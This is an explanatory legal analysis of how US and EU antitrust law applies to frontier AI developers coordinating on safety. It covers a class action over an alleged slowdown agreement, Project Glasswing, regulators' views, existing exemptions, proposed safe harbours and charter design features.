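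The plaintiffs argue that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, so subscribers get less for their money. They don't object to any company slowing down by itself or asking the government for rules (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). But they say rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). This argument is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning about the engineers.

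The plaintiffs want triple damages, a jury trial and an order barring joint limits on the pace of development, compute and training, or release dates. Such an order would prevent these companies from using either of the riskier designs but leave each free to take its own safety measures.

The evidence is unusual because it is all public. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint has no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. The plaintiffs claim that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They put the events in this order:

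1. On 12 September Amodei's essay called for coordination, and added that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from competition law.
2. Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support the same day.
3. Two days later Altman wrote that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption.
4. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

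The plaintiffs argue that the request for a waiver proves the companies knew the risk, and that going ahead without one proves intent. They also cite July's "Pacing the Frontier" statement, which acknowledged competitive pressure against slowing down alone.

The argument that the companies agreed is weaker than this sequence suggests. Nobody said how much slower to go or for how long, and Hassabis and Musk both qualified their support. A company may ask for a waiver because its lawyers are cautious. The July statement mainly asked the government to act, and courts generally protect companies' right to petition the government. But the plaintiffs don't need a signed contract to prove an agreement. In the Texas cinema case, an invitation sent to every distributor, followed by matching conduct, was enough.

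Harm will be at least as hard to prove. Suppose slower progress made a $20 subscription worth 5% less. Each subscriber would lose $1 a month, or $3 once damages are tripled, and ten million subscribers could claim $30 million for each month the slowdown lasted. But the plaintiffs sued six days after the alleged agreement, when there had hardly been time for any model to fall behind, and someone has to estimate how good the models would have been without the agreement. Anthropic's later decision to delay its next training run gives the plaintiffs something more concrete to point to, although Anthropic says it acted alone.

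SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and move its part to arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*), and by 16 November a judge had refused the separation (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision doesn't address whether the companies broke the law. As of 5 December there was no known ruling on whether the main claim can go forward.

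A related case may help the defendants. ChatGPT users sued Microsoft for requiring OpenAI to use only Microsoft's cloud, and a federal judge in California dismissed their competition claim but refused to send the case to arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. However, Microsoft was OpenAI's supplier in that dispute, and courts are usually more tolerant of agreements between a supplier and a customer than between rivals.

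### Does Project Glasswing restrain trade?

Critics have also applied Section 1 to Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview. AI Central notes that members also shared sensitive technical information, and cites an April article in the journal ProMarket arguing that the arrangement could be an illegal restraint of trade. A security company without early access might have lost customers to a competitor that had it.

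One weakness in the critics' argument is that a company acting alone can generally choose its customers, and Anthropic chose the members itself. Their case would be much stronger if members had helped decide whom to exclude, or had used the project to discuss their own prices and products. Under the rule of reason, a court would ask whether the restrictions were closely tied to the security purpose and whether they favoured the companies that set them. It could rule against the project without deciding that Anthropic had invented the danger.

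Anthropic's move in October to published entry requirements probably lowers the risk, since refused applicants can see why. Limiting the exclusive period to the time defenders need for repairs would lower it further.

### What the enforcers think

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman who likened the companies' push for both regulation and an exemption to moat-digging, said in September that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of it. He was giving a personal opinion and added that President Trump would set the government's AI policy, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the exemption request a pretext for building a cartel. Republican senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. The companies had approached Congress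 and federal regulators about a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Yet the same administration told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves, and the president signed an accord under which rival executives will meet regularly. This encouragement does not protect the companies from antitrust law. In the 1930s oil companies jointly bought up surplus petrol to support its price, and later argued that federal officials had known about it and approved. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised the scheme. A later administration could also prosecute what this one tolerates, and customers and state attorneys general can sue regardless of federal policy.

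Even an investigation that finds no violation would be expensive. It could last for years, require millions of pages of documents and lead officials to collect the devices of several hundred employees, according to Clubic. Companies may therefore avoid cooperation that would probably be lawful.

### Existing protections and their gaps

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research, testing and production, and since 2004 it has also covered bodies that write standards. If companies notify the Justice Department and the FTC of a joint venture, courts have to judge it under the rule of reason, a company that loses pays only its customers' actual losses rather than three times that amount, and one that wins may recover its legal fees.

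The act suits a shared testing laboratory or a jointly written test very well. But it excludes agreements that restrict how members market, distribute or provide their products, and exchanges of commercial information that the venture doesn't reasonably need. Agreements on release windows therefore fall outside it, and Felstead thinks agreements to pause development probably do too. The key protection refers to making or performing a contract, so informal cooperation may not qualify.

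Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter before they start a project. The department may reply that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. A favourable letter is reassuring, but it describes only the department's present intention and doesn't stop customers or states from suing. If the department declines to say, the companies could be worse off for having asked, since they would have drawn attention to themselves and gained nothing.

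Section 708 of the Defense Production Act comes closest to covering release windows and compute caps. It lets the president invite companies to make voluntary agreements that serve national defence, which the act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. The attorney general has to find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose, and officials supervise the meetings. A company that acts within the agreement has a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the procedure in 2020 to let competing suppliers coordinate the supply of scarce medical equipment during the pandemic.

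This exemption, unlike one written for AI, needs no new law. But it depends on a president who has ridiculed fears about AI, and it involves the government in the coordination, which some developers would dislike and foreign ones might refuse. It also provides no defence in a European court.

Federal guidance used to help with the easier cases. The 2000 guidelines on competitor collaboration described "safety zones" in which the agencies would normally leave companies alone, such as collaborations with no more than 20% of a market. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they relied on outdated policy. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) notes that Ferguson, then a commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on a replacement, but they hadn't published one by July. The old safety zones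 would have been of little use to the leading developers, because their combined market share is too large. Guidance that addressed AI safety directly would help more, though it wouldn't bind the courts.

### Europe and the carmakers

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "production, markets, technical development, or investment". A cap on training compute could fall under all four. Companies can defend an agreement by showing that it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition. They could make a safety argument on these grounds, but they would have to prove every point.

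In July 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million, about $1 billion, for colluding on technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. In technical meetings held over more than five years, they and Daimler agreed on the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid and on how far a car should run between refills. They also reassured one another that none would clean exhaust better than the law required, although the technology allowed it. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel. The Commission had never before condemned a cartel solely for restricting technical development, with no agreement on prices or market shares.

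The carmakers' case counts only partly against AI developers who slow down together, because the carmakers conspired to do less for the public than they could, while the developers would be slowing down to make their models safer. The case is more relevant to a shared safety standard. If developers agreed to run the required tests and promised not to go further, so that none looked better to cautious customers, they would be doing what the carmakers did. Roger Alford, a law professor and former Justice Department official, warns that companies that agreed to withhold safety measures could face similar "quality-fixing" claims in the United States.

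The Commission also told the carmakers which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, including a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid and joint work on software, but it did not accept a common ceiling on performance.

European law is also strict about messages that pass through a shared system. The administrator of Eturas, a Lithuanian travel-booking platform, sent travel agencies a notice that their online discounts would be capped at 3%. The EU's highest court ruled in 2016 that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in collusion unless they distanced themselves, for example by objecting or reporting it. A developer that silently accepts a coordinator's suggestion to delay a release could face the same presumption.

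### Should Congress create a safe harbour?

Felstead argues that legal uncertainty deters safety work that courts would probably allow, and that Congress could remove this uncertainty with a narrow exemption. One of his proposals would amend the research act to permit output limits demonstrably linked to reducing a risk. Companies would have to agree on the limits through a transparent process, and the limits would be temporary and subject to review. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a separate exemption, modelled on the cybersecurity law, for information or assistance that helps prevent, investigate or mitigate a "frontier model risk". Under that exemption, the government could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct.

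Opponents doubt that an exemption would stay narrow. The leading developers would have a strong say in what counts as a risk, and they already have financial ties to one another's backers and suppliers. For instance, Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and rents computing power to Anthropic. Developers legally allowed to pause together could time their pauses to suit their product launches. Aidan Gomez of Cohere objects to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

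OpenAI thinks the companies can start cooperating without a waiver. Lehane saw no need for one to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google, and several competition experts agree that existing doctrines allow cooperation against catastrophic risks. OpenAI and Amodei disagree less than it seems, because they are mostly discussing different activities. OpenAI is probably right that sharing alerts and test standards needs no waiver, and Amodei is right to worry about the legality of limits on pace. The Law Reform Institute's draft would therefore mainly protect the cooperation that least needs it, though it would still reassure nervous lawyers.

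A legal requirement would be cleaner than a waiver. If a statute required every developer to stop when its model crossed a certain threshold, obeying it wouldn't be a conspiracy, and the developers wouldn't be choosing the threshold. States might have a similar power. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld a California programme that limited how many raisins growers could sell, because the state had ordered it. Later cases require a state to express such a policy clearly and supervise it actively. In September five state legislators called for an agreed pacing framework, but their call met neither requirement, so a company that acted on it wouldn't be protected.

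### Design features that lower the risk

| Feature | If a court sees a bare limit on output | If a court weighs harm against benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A law requires the halt | Removes the problem | Removes the problem |
| Each developer decides alone after an alert | Leaves no agreement to condemn | Leaves no agreement to weigh |
| The coordinator doesn't pass on rivals' plans or replies | Weakens the evidence of an agreement | Reduces the harm |
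| The limit serves a joint project, such as a shared test | May persuade the court to weigh the benefits | Helps to justify the limit |
| An outside test triggers the limit, which has an end date | Helps little | Shows that the limit is no wider than necessary |
| Anyone may join, and members may exceed the standard | Helps little | Reduces the harm, especially in Europe |

Holland & Knight's distinction between joint research and independent timetables is the easiest to build into a charter. The charter could state that no filing, warning or panel decision requires a developer to delay a release, and bar executives who control launch dates from technical meetings. Lawyers could attend and keep minutes, which would help show that nobody had made a deal. But this charter would give up the binding windows and the negotiations between executives that make a dispute procedure effective.

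The safest substitute for a joint halt is a promise that each developer makes alone and without conditions, and that an outsider can check. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve its successors is an example. A promise to stop only if competitors also stop would do more to persuade them, but it is also an invitation to agree. A developer that promises unconditionally must stop even if its rivals continue, so it is likely to promise only a short wait.
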